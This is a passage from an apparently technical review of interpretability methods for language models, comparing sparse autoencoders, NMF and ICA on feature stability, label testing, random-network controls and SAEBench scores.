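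SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features when they were larger or had more active features per token, and a larger fraction when they were trained for longer. SAEs with an older design, which penalises the sum of the coefficients, also agreed more than TopK SAEs. Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its closest counterpart in the other SAE was almost unrelated. A clear label therefore does not show that a feature will recur.

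Barez and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that often fewer than half of SAE features persist across seeds, and they recommend reporting stability alongside the reconstruction loss. The share varies a lot between settings, though. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. The smaller dictionary and the easier criterion, which compared only writing directions, may explain part of the difference from the Pythia result.

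Although the average doesn't show it, many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. The unstable features were active less often, and removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. Word fragments also appeared far more often in descriptions of unstable features. An analyst who keeps only recurring features would probably lose little of the overall reconstruction but might lose rare details.

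Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features often come from the same region of activation space, which each SAE divides differently. This is the same problem as in the two-unit example, where all three pairs span the same plane. To test for it in a factorisation, the analyst can compare the subspaces that two groups of components span:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac1r \lVert U^{\top}U' \rVert_F^2,$$

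where the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, and $r$ is their dimension. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $r/d$ for random ones in $d$ dimensions. The baseline matters for large groups. Two random subspaces with 480 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions have an overlap of about 0.63, and the unstable features had an effective dimension of roughly that size.

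The amount of data also affects which features appear. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder choose the same counterpart | Both similarities also above 0.7 |
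|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

With 5 million tokens, the SAE preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but hardly any of its features closely matched the reference's. This is strong evidence that good reconstruction and reproducible features are different goals.

These percentages may overstate how often features recur. Ghosh and colleagues give the index numbers of three matched pairs of features from a larger SAE, and in two pairs the number is the same in both SAEs. With about 65,000 features, that would almost never happen unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. Shared starting weights can make SAEs look more alike than independent runs would. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about earlier work that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, because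 every SAE in that work had been trained with the same seed.

### Stability against reconstruction

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on SAEs and factorisations of image-model activations. They trained each method four times with different seeds and measured stability as the average cosine similarity between components after the best one-to-one matching. They report a similar pattern when they changed 5 or 10 per cent of the data. The results below are for the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 components per method. $R^2$ is the percentage of activation variance that the reconstruction explains.

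| Method | $R^2$ | Stability | Highest similarity within a dictionary | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 83.9 | 0.710 | 0.838 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5 | 0.542 | 0.728 | 141.6 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.925 | 0.999 | 5.4 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5 | 0.933 | 0.999 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3 | 0.927 | 0.973 | 5.9 |

The two factorisations were far more stable than the ordinary SAEs but explained much less of the variance. Fel and colleagues interpret a stability near 0.5 as a sign that about half the concepts remain and the rest are new. However, the average would be the same if every component had moved to a similarity of 0.5. Paulo and Belrose found that some features were shared and others were not, which makes the interpretation plausible, but the distribution of similarities would be better evidence.

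The last two columns give reason for caution about the high scores. A highest similarity of 0.999 means that at least two components in the same dictionary are almost identical. The stable rank is the sum of the dictionary's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A value of 5.4 means that the components have a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.43 with a single common direction, compared with 0.08 for the TopK SAE. If all the components in a dictionary resemble each other, it is easier to find a good match in the next run, so a useless dictionary can still score well. For example, a dictionary of 2,000 copies of the average activation would have perfect stability.

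Fel and colleagues treat a low stable rank as a sign of useful structure, and they may be right. To find out how much the low rank contributes to stability, they could compare each component with its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. If those similarities were also around 0.9, a stability of 0.925 would be little evidence that the same components recur.

**The archetypal SAE** tries to combine the accuracy of an SAE with the stability of a factorisation by keeping each component close to real activations, much as convex NMF does. Component $j$ is

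$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ij}c_i + \lambda_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_{ij} = 1,$$

where the $c_i$ are 32,000 cluster centres from k-means. Training adjusts the weights $w_{ij}$ and, in the relaxed version, a correction $\lambda_j$ of limited length. The relaxed version explained nearly as much variance as the TopK SAE, with a stability of 0.927.

Some of this stability may come from the initialisation. In the published code, component $j$ always starts at cluster centre $j$, so if the four runs used the same centres in the same order, they started from the same components. Ordinary SAEs usually start from random directions. Repeating the k-means step with a new seed and new data for each run would remove this advantage.

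Fel and colleagues separately tested whether the methods recover known objects, which stability does not measure. They made twelve sets of collages, each picture containing four different objects from a collection of 9 to 20. They gave each method exactly as many components as there were objects and measured how accurately the best single component detected each object. With DINOv2, the average accuracy was 0.809 for ICA, 0.830 for semi-NMF, 0.814 for the TopK SAE and 0.948 for the archetypal SAE without the correction.

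Always answering "absent" is correct 80 per cent of the time with 20 objects and 56 per cent with 9, so the accuracies of about 0.81 for ICA and the TopK SAE are less impressive than they look. Semi-NMF was only slightly better, despite its much higher stability in the earlier test. The archetypal SAE's lead is large enough to suggest that keeping components near the data helped it find the objects, at least when the analyst knew the correct number in advance.

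## Labelling components and testing the labels

Even a component that recurs in every fit is only a list of weights, so an analyst who wants to use it in an explanation has to work out what it responds to. Analysts usually read the text where the component is strongest and write down what the examples have in common. This easily produces convincing labels, some of them wrong, so most of the work is testing them.

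### From examples to a label

Liu and Han labelled ICA components by hand, and most of their protocol works for other factorisations too. With a final step added, it runs as follows:

1. Read the tokens with the highest scores, along with the text before them.
2. Read some tokens with middling scores, some with scores near zero and some with the opposite sign.
3. Write a short label.
4. Write new prompts that should activate the component if the label is right, and closely matched prompts that should not.
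5. Remove text from the start of a prompt, a little at a time, and see when the component stops responding.
6. Ablate the component or steer with it, and check whether the output changes as the label predicts.

If a test fails, the analyst revises the label and tries again. Liu and Han's protocol ends with the fifth step, so their labels describe when a component is active but not how the model uses it. An intervention can help show how it is used. For example, amplifying the neurons for one weekday raised that day's logit.

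The second step matters because the highest scores may come from a small part of what a component does. Suppose a component scores 10 on 100 tokens about banking and 4 on 10,000 tokens about other things. The top examples are all about banking, yet the other tokens account for 94 per cent of the component's squared scores. Liu and Han look at weaker examples only when the pattern is ambiguous, so they would miss a case like this, where the top examples show a clear pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) tests for this problem by scoring each label on randomly chosen fragments of text, to see how well a description of the top examples covers the whole range.

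The analyst should judge each example only by the text up to that token, because the model has not yet processed anything later. One of Liu and Han's test paragraphs ends by contrasting a bank that has vaults with "a bank of earth". The words "of earth" show that the last "bank" is a river bank, but they come after it, and GPT-2's finance components are still active at that "bank". Plotting a component's score over a whole sentence also helps. One GPT-2 component rises at "bank" and stays active at "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", so "finance" describes it better than "bank" does.

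### Two signs, two labels

The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, so its label has to record whether it describes the positive or the negative side. Liu and Han's component for the word "after" scores about −22 on that word. An analyst who overlooked the minus sign might try to steer GPT-2 towards "after" by adding the component's column of $Z$, which would push the activation away from that word.

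Often only one side of a component, positive or negative, has a clear meaning. Because the scores average zero, a component that scores −10 on 1 per cent of tokens could score about +0.1 on all the others, so its positive side would contain only ordinary text. Other components have strong scores on both sides, and the meanings of the two sides can be opposite or unrelated. Liu and Han therefore label each side separately.

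### Examples from the coefficient matrix

Semi-NMF avoids the problem of signs because its coefficients are never negative. The analyst sorts a row of $Y$ to find the tokens with the largest coefficients for that component, which are also the tokens that most influenced it during the fit. For one Llama component, the top contexts that Shafran and colleagues list include "establishing a coherent code" and "schools must implement a comprehensive framework", and the label is "Implementing / establishing".

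Shafran and colleagues automated the rest. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from the top contexts, and they tested it with their detection score, using five sentences about the concept and five neutral ones. More than 75 per cent of components were more similar to the sentences about their label than to the neutral ones. But a label unrelated to its component would pass this test by chance half the time, so the total would also be 75 per cent if half the labels were right and always passed, and the other half were unrelated. The average detection scores suggest that many labels do better than barely passing. Still, neutral sentences are easy controls, since a component for Saturdays would probably pass with the label "Saturday", "weekend" or "dates". Repeating the same sentences with "Tuesday" in place of "Saturday" would separate these labels.

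The test also measures similarity differently: the labels are based on a token's coefficients, which depend on all the components, while the test uses the cosine similarity between the activation and one component. With the components $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the activation $(1,1)$ has coefficients of 0 and 1, but its cosine similarity to the first component is 0.71. To test a label on new text using coefficients, the analyst can hold $Z$ fixed and find them by nonnegative least squares.

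For later layers, Shafran and colleagues label a component by its effect on the output. They multiply it by $W_{\text{out}}$ and then by the unembedding matrix, which turns a residual-stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The label describes the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. It can differ from a label based on the inputs that activate the component without either being wrong. For example, a component that is active on "Barack" and raises the score of "Obama" could be labelled a first-name component by its inputs and a surname component by its outputs.

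### Testing "After"

The component for "after" comes from the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Liu and Han tested its label with two pairs of prompts. The score is the component's score at the word in bold, and the rank is its position among all components at that word, ordered by absolute score.

| Prompt | Should activate it? | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| I went outside to play **after** I finished my homework. | yes | −22.4 | 1 |
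| The puppy ran **after** the ball. | yes | −22.7 | 1 |
| I went outside to play **when** I finished my homework. | no | −1.0 | 18 |
| The puppy ran **through** the ball. | no | +1.5 | 21 |

The first "after" is about time and the second is about pursuit, but their scores are almost the same. "When" is also about time and barely activates the component. The component seems to detect the word "after" regardless of its meaning, so a label such as "order in time" would be wrong. The four prompts do not show whether "afterwards" or "later" would activate it.

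Testing a component that depends on context requires prompts that keep the target word and change its surroundings. Liu and Han labelled one component in a later layer "Gaming language". It scores 16.4 in a sentence about healers who "get overwhelmed by the damage" and −0.3 in one about a team that "gets overwhelmed by the workload". The two sentences have nearly the same grammar, so grammar cannot explain the difference.

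Matched prompts rule out only the alternative explanations that someone thought to include. Neuronpedia labels one SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B as positive affirmations and encouragement. Liu and Han tried three sentences and concluded that the feature is closer to a gendered narrative. Its activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman passionate about books, travel, beauty and cheese, 77.0 on one about a man with the same interests, and 40.75 on one about a man passionate about cars, football and video games. Changing the interests lowered the activation more than changing the sex did. But all three sentences are enthusiastic, so they can't show how much the feature depends on enthusiasm. A fourth sentence, about a woman who finds books and travel boring, would help test that.

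### How many components have a usable label?

Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each of three models and labelled the side of each that had the strongest example. Of the 150 components, 142 received a usable label: 49 in GPT-2 Small, 48 in Gemma 2 2B and 45 in Qwen 3.5 2B Base. The annotators had high confidence in 127 of the labels, medium confidence in 8 and low confidence in 7, where the label explains only part of the behaviour.

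A second auditor then examined the 127 high-confidence labels. For each one, the auditor looked at the evidence, wrote new prompts, some that should activate the component and some that should not, ran them through the model and scored the label from 0 to 10. The auditor judged 121 labels supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong. The 121 supported labels cover 81 per cent of the original 150 components.

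The auditor also suggested more precise wording, and some of the changes are larger than one would expect from the scores. "Scientific research, Citation" scored 9, but the auditor suggested changing it to "scientific reference-title final period". A sentence about the team that published a famous paper is about scientific research, but it left the component almost inactive, with a score of 0.1. The original label would have misled someone who used the component to find discussions of research.

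The audit is good evidence that a person can usually find a testable description of an ICA component, but its percentages call for caution. Liu and Han call the annotators experts but don't give their names, number or relation to the project. The second auditor saw the first label before testing it, which makes agreement more likely. The audit covers one side of each component and leaves out components that had not converged.

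More importantly, the paper describes no blind control. The annotators knew they were labelling ICA components, and they did not label random directions or SAE features under the same protocol. We therefore can't tell how much of the 142 out of 150 is due to ICA rather than to the model's activations or the annotators' persistence. Having annotators label a mix of all three kinds of direction, without knowing which is which, would answer this.

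### How much text a component needs

Removing text from the start of a prompt shows how much context a component depends on. Liu and Han measure this with the effective receptive field (ERF), the shortest stretch of text that restores the component's response. They start from the component's strongest example and add every example with the same sign and more than half its score, which usually gives about 20. For each example, they run the model on the target token alone, then on the last two tokens, and so on up to 11. They count the response as restored when the component has its original sign and is among the 15 strongest at the target token. The ERF is

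$$\mathrm{ERF} = \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell_i,$$

where $m$ is the number of examples and $\ell_i$ is the shortest length that restores the response in example $i$, or 11 if none does. Examples that need 1, 2 and 6 tokens give an ERF of 3.

The component for "after" has an ERF of 1, so the word alone is enough to activate it. A component that responds to references to a spokesperson has an ERF of 5.3. The components with the largest ERFs are often most common in middle layers.

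Components with high kurtosis tend to have a small ERF, probably because responses to a single word or short phrase are rare and strong, which produces heavy tails. The rank correlation is between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models, so there are many exceptions. For example, a component for citation markers in Gemma has an excess kurtosis of 94 and an ERF of 7.5. Components that respond to a word or short phrase are also easier to label from their top examples, because the cause is at the target token. In the audit, seven of the eight components without a usable label had an ERF of at least 4.6. An analyst who keeps only clearly labelled components will therefore keep mostly detectors for words and short phrases, and may underestimate how much the layer does with longer contexts.

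The ERF probably makes components look more local than they are, because a response can count as restored at a fraction of its original size. The component for scientific references scores −9.5 and −16.0 on two real references. It scores −2.1 on a control sentence that should not activate it, but this still ranks 14th, so the rule would count it as a restored response. A stricter rule would also require at least half of the original score.

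The rule can also overestimate the ERF. Context cannot affect the embedding layer, so one token should always be enough, yet one embedding component in Gemma has an ERF of 1.7. This is probably because the component is outside the top 15 on a few of its own examples, which then count as 11. An analyst can avoid this by excluding examples where the component does not meet the rule even with the full text. Liu and Han list a more principled measure as future work.

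### Why convincing top examples can mislead

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, describe a neuron in BERT that seemed to have an obvious meaning. Its top examples from Quora were all questions about the meaning of a song, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Someone with only one of these datasets would have labelled the neuron confidently, with no reason to doubt the label.

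To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues took more than 600,000 sentences from four datasets and recorded BERT's final vector for each sentence. They showed annotators sets of ten sentences from one dataset at a time. Some sets were the top examples for a neuron, some were the top examples for a random direction, and others were random sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set was random. Both annotators found a pattern in the following shares:

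| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns in the top examples were real, since random sentences rarely had any. But random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

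The main cause is that similar sentences have similar vectors. Suppose sentences about football lie near $(3,1)$, recipes near $(1,3)$ and court cases near $(2,-2)$. The top examples for the direction $(1,0)$ are all about football. In a dataset without football, they are all about court cases. The direction represents neither subject, and its top examples come from whichever cluster lies furthest along it. The four real datasets occupy different regions of BERT's space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy.

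Some directions do have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, and counted common words in each group. Within a single dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs did so in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce, but most of the relationships found in one dataset did not hold in all four.

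The annotators were another source of error. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions, so a label may depend on who wrote it. In the Quora data, the 1 per cent of sentences furthest from the others also supplied 48 per cent of all top examples. The illusion remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these outliers, but it is worth checking whether the same few passages dominate the examples for many components.

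These results concern whole sentences in one older model, and Liu and Han's matched prompts are a much stricter test than looking for a pattern in ten sentences. Most random directions would probably fail the matched-prompt test. But Liu and Han took all their top examples from one collection of documents, and the problem is even greater for semi-NMF components fitted to 200 generated sentences. Collecting top examples from at least two or three very different datasets before writing the label would address this. The same applies to image models, where a component that looks like "boat" in holiday photographs may respond to something else in medical scans.

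### Readable components in untrained networks

Even a label that holds on every dataset may describe the text more than anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training.

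For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a label and then used it to judge whether marked tokens in a passage activated the feature. In many settings, the labels for random networks scored about as well as those for the trained model. The scores overlapped for the largest model, but for the smallest, labels for the trained model scored clearly higher. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that such scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones, which fits the results for small models.

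A further comparison shows that the scores have some meaning. Heap and colleagues ran the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word had a different vector each time. The scores fell almost to chance. A random network, by contrast, gives each word a consistent vector and mixes it with its context consistently. A feature can therefore respond to the word "after" without any training, and the label "after" describes it correctly.

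What the random networks lacked was more complex features. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$ in its top examples. (With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is in bits.) A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. In the trained model, entropy rose with depth. In the random networks, it was mostly lower and did not rise in the same way.

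Another useful comparison is to randomise the method instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when an SAE's encoder was frozen at random values, so that each feature's activation came from a random projection, roughly 30 per cent of features still had an interpretability score above 0.7.

NMF and ICA need the same controls, particularly because many of their clearest components are simple. In Liu and Han's audit, 54 of the 150 components responded mainly to particular words. Some of these, like the one for "after", might well appear in a random network. Others, like the one for "seem" and "appear", group words with similar meanings, which should require at least trained embeddings.

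An analyst can randomise the weights while matching each matrix's mean and variance, run the same text through the network, and fit the same method with the same $k$. Repeating this with the trained embeddings kept and the other weights randomised would show how much of the result comes from the embeddings alone. Annotators should then label components from all the networks, and random directions from the trained one, without knowing which is which. Comparing only the share of usable labels would repeat the problem that Heap and colleagues found, so the analyst should also compare the components' entropy and ERF. For image models, the analyst can check whether NMF heat maps from a random network also outline sky or grass, since colour and texture alone may be enough to separate these regions.

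## Comparing the components with sparse autoencoders

For several open models, an analyst who has labelled a set of components can easily check whether an SAE would have given better ones, because researchers have already published SAEs trained on many layers.

### How the methods differ

NMF, semi-NMF and SAEs all try to reconstruct the activations, while ICA looks for non-Gaussian scores. An SAE also learns an encoder, which calculates the coefficients of a new activation $a$ in one step:

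$$y = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero, such as a ReLU or a rule that keeps only the largest values.

| | Semi-NMF | ICA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of components | usually hundreds | at most one per dimension | usually tens of thousands |
| Coefficients for one token | nonnegative, mostly above zero | either sign, nearly all nonzero | nonnegative, nearly all zero |
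| Coding a new token | solve a nonnegative least-squares problem | multiply by a matrix | run the encoder |

Semi-NMF and SAEs are sparse in different ways. A sparse semi-NMF component involves few neurons, but most components are present to some degree on any given token. An SAE describes a single token more briefly because it uses few features for each one, although each feature can involve every dimension. ICA gives 768 scores for each token in GPT-2 Small, so Liu and Han list only the five strongest.

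An encoder is fast but can't always find the right coefficients. Take the three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier superposition example, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the activation is $v_1 + v_2$, and the smallest nonnegative coefficients that reconstruct it are 1, 1 and 0. An encoder that takes dot products and discards negative values returns $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and 0, although it correctly returns 1, 0 and 0 when only the first feature is present. Other weights don't solve the problem. For the first coefficient to stay at 1 when either of the other features is added, the encoder's weights for that coefficient would need a zero dot product with both $v_2$ and $v_3$. Because the three directions sum to zero, the dot product with $v_1$ would then be zero too. Barez and colleagues say that SAEs are much faster than older sparse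 coding methods, which solve for the coefficients afresh each time, but may give less sparse descriptions than are possible.

Training SAEs takes far more data and computation than fitting ICA. Liu and Han cite figures for Gemma Scope, a set of hundreds of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the project stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used more than a fifth as much computation as the training of GPT-3. Liu and Han fitted ICA to a million activations per layer, thousands of times fewer. The fitted ICA matrices are also smaller than an SAE. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the two matrices contain about 11 million numbers, compared with about 75 million for an SAE with 16,384 features.

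Researchers who study Gemma 2 can download trained SAEs for free, so they have little reason to worry about the compute needed to train them. That compute matters when they study a new model, a fine-tuned one or a part of the network that no published SAE covers. A method that needs little compute also makes it practical to fit a separate set of components for each dataset.

### One problem with different constraints

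Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, treat NMF and SAEs as versions of one problem. In the notation used here, each method minimises $\lVert A - ZY \rVert_F^2$, and they write that the methods "only differ in their constraints":

| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| ACE, a clustering method | each column of $Y$ contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere |
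| ICE | the components are perpendicular and have length one |
| CRAFT | $Z \ge 0$ and $Y \ge 0$ |
| Archetypal analysis | each component is a weighted average of activations |
| SAE | an encoder calculates $Y$, with at most a fixed number of nonzero entries per column |

Semi-NMF is not on their list but fits easily, with $Y \ge 0$ as its only constraint.

If the coefficients are nonnegative, a set of components can reconstruct only the vectors in its cone, the set of all $Zy$ with $y \ge 0$. The cone of $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ is the wedge between the horizontal axis and the diagonal. It contains $(3,1)$, which is twice the first component plus the second, but not $(0,1)$, because that would require subtracting the first component from the second.

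Rocchi and colleagues use cones to compare SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers trained to predict concepts that people have labelled. If an SAE has found a labelled concept, a few of its features should add up to the direction that the bottleneck model uses for that concept. The comparison doesn't require a single SAE feature to match each concept. The labelled concepts are only a partial reference, because people choose which ones to include.

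ICA scores can be negative, so ICA does not restrict activations to a cone of nonnegative combinations of its components. An analyst can make the scores nonnegative by replacing each component $z$ with two, $z$ and $-z$, but the cone is then the entire space that the components span. With as many components as dimensions, the cone contains every direction, meaningful or not, so finding a concept inside it is uninformative.

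A large SAE can have the same problem. Nonnegative combinations of three directions at 120 degrees reach every point in a plane, and in general one more component than there are dimensions can be enough to reach every point in a space. Rocchi and colleagues therefore also measure how few features a concept needs and whether those features are active on the right images.

Their statement that all the methods have nonnegative coefficients does not quite follow from the list. The constraint they give for ICE allows negative coefficients, and the best solution under that constraint alone is PCA without centring. A bigger, practical limitation is that the shared formula describes both 100 components fitted to 200 sentences and 16,000 features trained on billions of tokens, so a difference between their results may come from the data as much as from the constraints.

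### The 2023 comparison with ICA

ICA's reputation as a weak baseline comes largely from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, in which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that SAE features scored higher on interpretability than ICA components. They used a language model to describe each feature from text that activated it, and then to predict the feature's activations on other text from the description alone. A feature's score measured how closely the predictions matched its actual activations.

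One of the authors later remarked on a forum that ICA was fitted on 10 to 50 times less data than the SAEs. This could have mattered, since ICA tends to fit single odd tokens when it has too little data. Liu and Han add that the 2023 study used scikit-learn's ordinary FastICA. Plain FastICA often fails to converge on language-model activations, so some of the study's components may not have converged.

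These are good reasons to distrust the size of the gap, but they don't reverse the result. Liu and Han used human annotators and different benchmarks rather than repeating the 2023 test with their improved fits, so their work doesn't show how ICA would now score on automated interpretability. They do point out that the 2023 study found higher interpretability scores for features with higher kurtosis, which favours the idea behind ICA even though ICA itself did badly.

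### Predicting a topic from a few features

For a more direct comparison, Liu and Han ran ICA through two tests from SAEBench, a standard suite for evaluating SAEs. Sparse probing measures whether a small number of features is enough to recognise a concept. For news articles about world affairs, it works as follows:

1. Run each article through the model and calculate every feature at every token.
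2. Average each feature over the article.
3. Rank the features by how much their averages differ between articles about world affairs and other articles.
4. Train a linear classifier on the top $k$ features only, and test it on new articles.

Suppose one component averages 1.2 on articles about world affairs and 0.2 on the rest, while the component for the word "after" averages 0.3 on both. With $k = 1$, the classifier uses only the first component. Since the test is designed for nonnegative features, Liu and Han split each ICA component into a positive and a negative side, and the classifier can choose either.

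ICA was about as accurate as the public SAEs in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, averaged over eight datasets and two layers of each model. It did better than PCA in all three models, so non-Gaussian directions were more useful than directions of high variance. It also did better than ITDA, a sparse-coding method that needs little training.

An SAE's large dictionary may divide a broad topic among many narrow features, which could be a disadvantage when $k$ is small. Liu and Han tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with Matryoshka SAEs, whose training makes the first part of the dictionary usable on its own. The smaller versions still scored below ICA, so dictionary size alone does not explain ICA's good results.

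The averaging step may favour ICA. In the sentence about a bank that Liu and Han plotted for GPT-2, most SAE features peaked at one token or a very short stretch, while several ICA components stayed active across related words, like the finance component described earlier. A component that responds throughout a finance article has a reliable average, whereas a feature that responds only to "bank" averages zero if the article never uses the word. This would be an advantage for recognising topics, but it might not help an analyst who wants to know what happens at a particular token. The plots cover only a few sentences and scale each row to its own maximum, so they illustrate the difference but don't measure how common it is.

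### Removing a few features

The second test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), examines whether features can be used to remove one concept without disturbing others. It starts by training a separate classifier, or probe, for each class of article. For each class, it then finds the $N$ features most associated with that class, sets them to zero and measures how much accuracy every probe loses. With $C$ classes, the score is

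$$\mathrm{TPP} = \frac1C \sum_{c} \Bigl[\, \Delta_{cc} - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c' \ne c} \Delta_{cc'} \Bigr],$$

where $\Delta_{cc'}$ is the accuracy that the probe for class $c'$ loses when the features for class $c$ are removed. If removing the features for world affairs costs its own probe 25 percentage points and the other probes 2 points on average, that class contributes 0.23.

Liu and Han summarise the results as follows, with the same pattern in all three models:

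| Features removed | Effect of ICA | Compared with public SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| few to a moderate number | large for the intended class, small for the others | ICA higher |
| many | more damage to other classes | SAEs catch up and can lead |

One suggested reason ICA does worse when many features are removed is that it has fewer in total. In Gemma 2 2B, a full set of components has 4,608 sides, counting positive and negative sides separately. Removing 500 takes away 11 per cent of them, compared with 3 per cent for an SAE with 16,384 features. ICA is therefore the more promising choice for small edits, if the score can be trusted.

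### How reliable are these scores?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives reasons to doubt it. He ran each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE, from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and changed only the random seed of the test. The last column shows how far apart two scores from single runs must be before the difference is unlikely to be chance:

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
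|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Larger probing test, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

With 50 features removed, a single run can distinguish two methods only if one scores nearly twice as high as the other. This is a serious problem for Liu and Han's result, since ICA did best with a small or moderate number of features. However, they averaged over layers and datasets and found the same pattern in three models, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation.

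TPP seems to measure the wrong thing when many features are removed, and averaging can't fix that. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them throughout training. With 500 features removed, their TPP scores fell as training went on, so an SAE that had barely been trained would score higher than a fully trained one. Chanin concludes that nobody should use TPP to evaluate SAEs. The SAEs' recovery at large budgets is therefore as doubtful as ICA's lead at small ones. Liu and Han cite this audit and treat TPP as one piece of evidence among several.

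Their probing result is more reliable. The most reliable test in Chanin's audit was the larger version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets and chooses its regularisation strength by cross-validation. Testing ICA with it would be a worthwhile next step. Chanin also found that different tests agreed moderately on the ranking of very different SAEs (an average rank correlation of 0.44) but hardly at all on the ranking of similar ones (0.08). ICA and an SAE are very different, so comparing them probably depends less on the choice of test than comparing two versions of the same SAE.

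### Do ICA and SAEs find the same directions?

Similar probing accuracy doesn't mean that the methods find the same features. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the public SAE feature in the same layer whose writing direction had the largest absolute cosine with it. They then checked whether that feature was active on the component's strongest example. Among the components from their human audit, those with the lowest, median and highest cosine in each model were:

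| Model and layer | Label of the ICA component | Cosine | SAE feature on the same token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 0 | water, removed | 0.10 | inactive |
| GPT-2 Small, 0 | after | 0.44 | strongest of all features |
| GPT-2 Small, 10 | conditional repetition | 0.75 | 14th strongest |
| Gemma 2 2B, 6 | "71" in a reference number | 0.09 | inactive |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | accusation of bad behaviour | 0.43 | 33rd strongest |
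| Gemma 2 2B, 24 | female-centred narrative | 0.73 | 3rd strongest |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base, 1 | certain name | 0.08 | inactive |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base, 18 | study protocol | 0.42 | strongest of all features |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base, 22 | either/or, whether/or | 0.68 | 3rd strongest |

Taking the best match among many directions raises these numbers. With about 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best absolute cosine would be around 0.15. The median of 0.44 is well above that, so chance alone does not explain the overlap. The lowest value is below 0.15, so the SAE has no single feature for that component.

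An SAE feature and an ICA component can behave similarly even when the cosine between them is moderate. The SAE feature nearest to the "after" component has a cosine of only 0.44 with it, yet it is the strongest SAE feature on the component's top example. The cosine may be lower because of how ICA treats correlated features. In the earlier example of animals and dogs, the ICA component for dogs had the direction $z_A + z_D$. An SAE might store "dog" as $z_D$ alone, and if $z_A$ and $z_D$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two versions is 0.71. A single top example is limited evidence, and a comparison over many tokens would show how often features and components with moderate cosines behave similarly.

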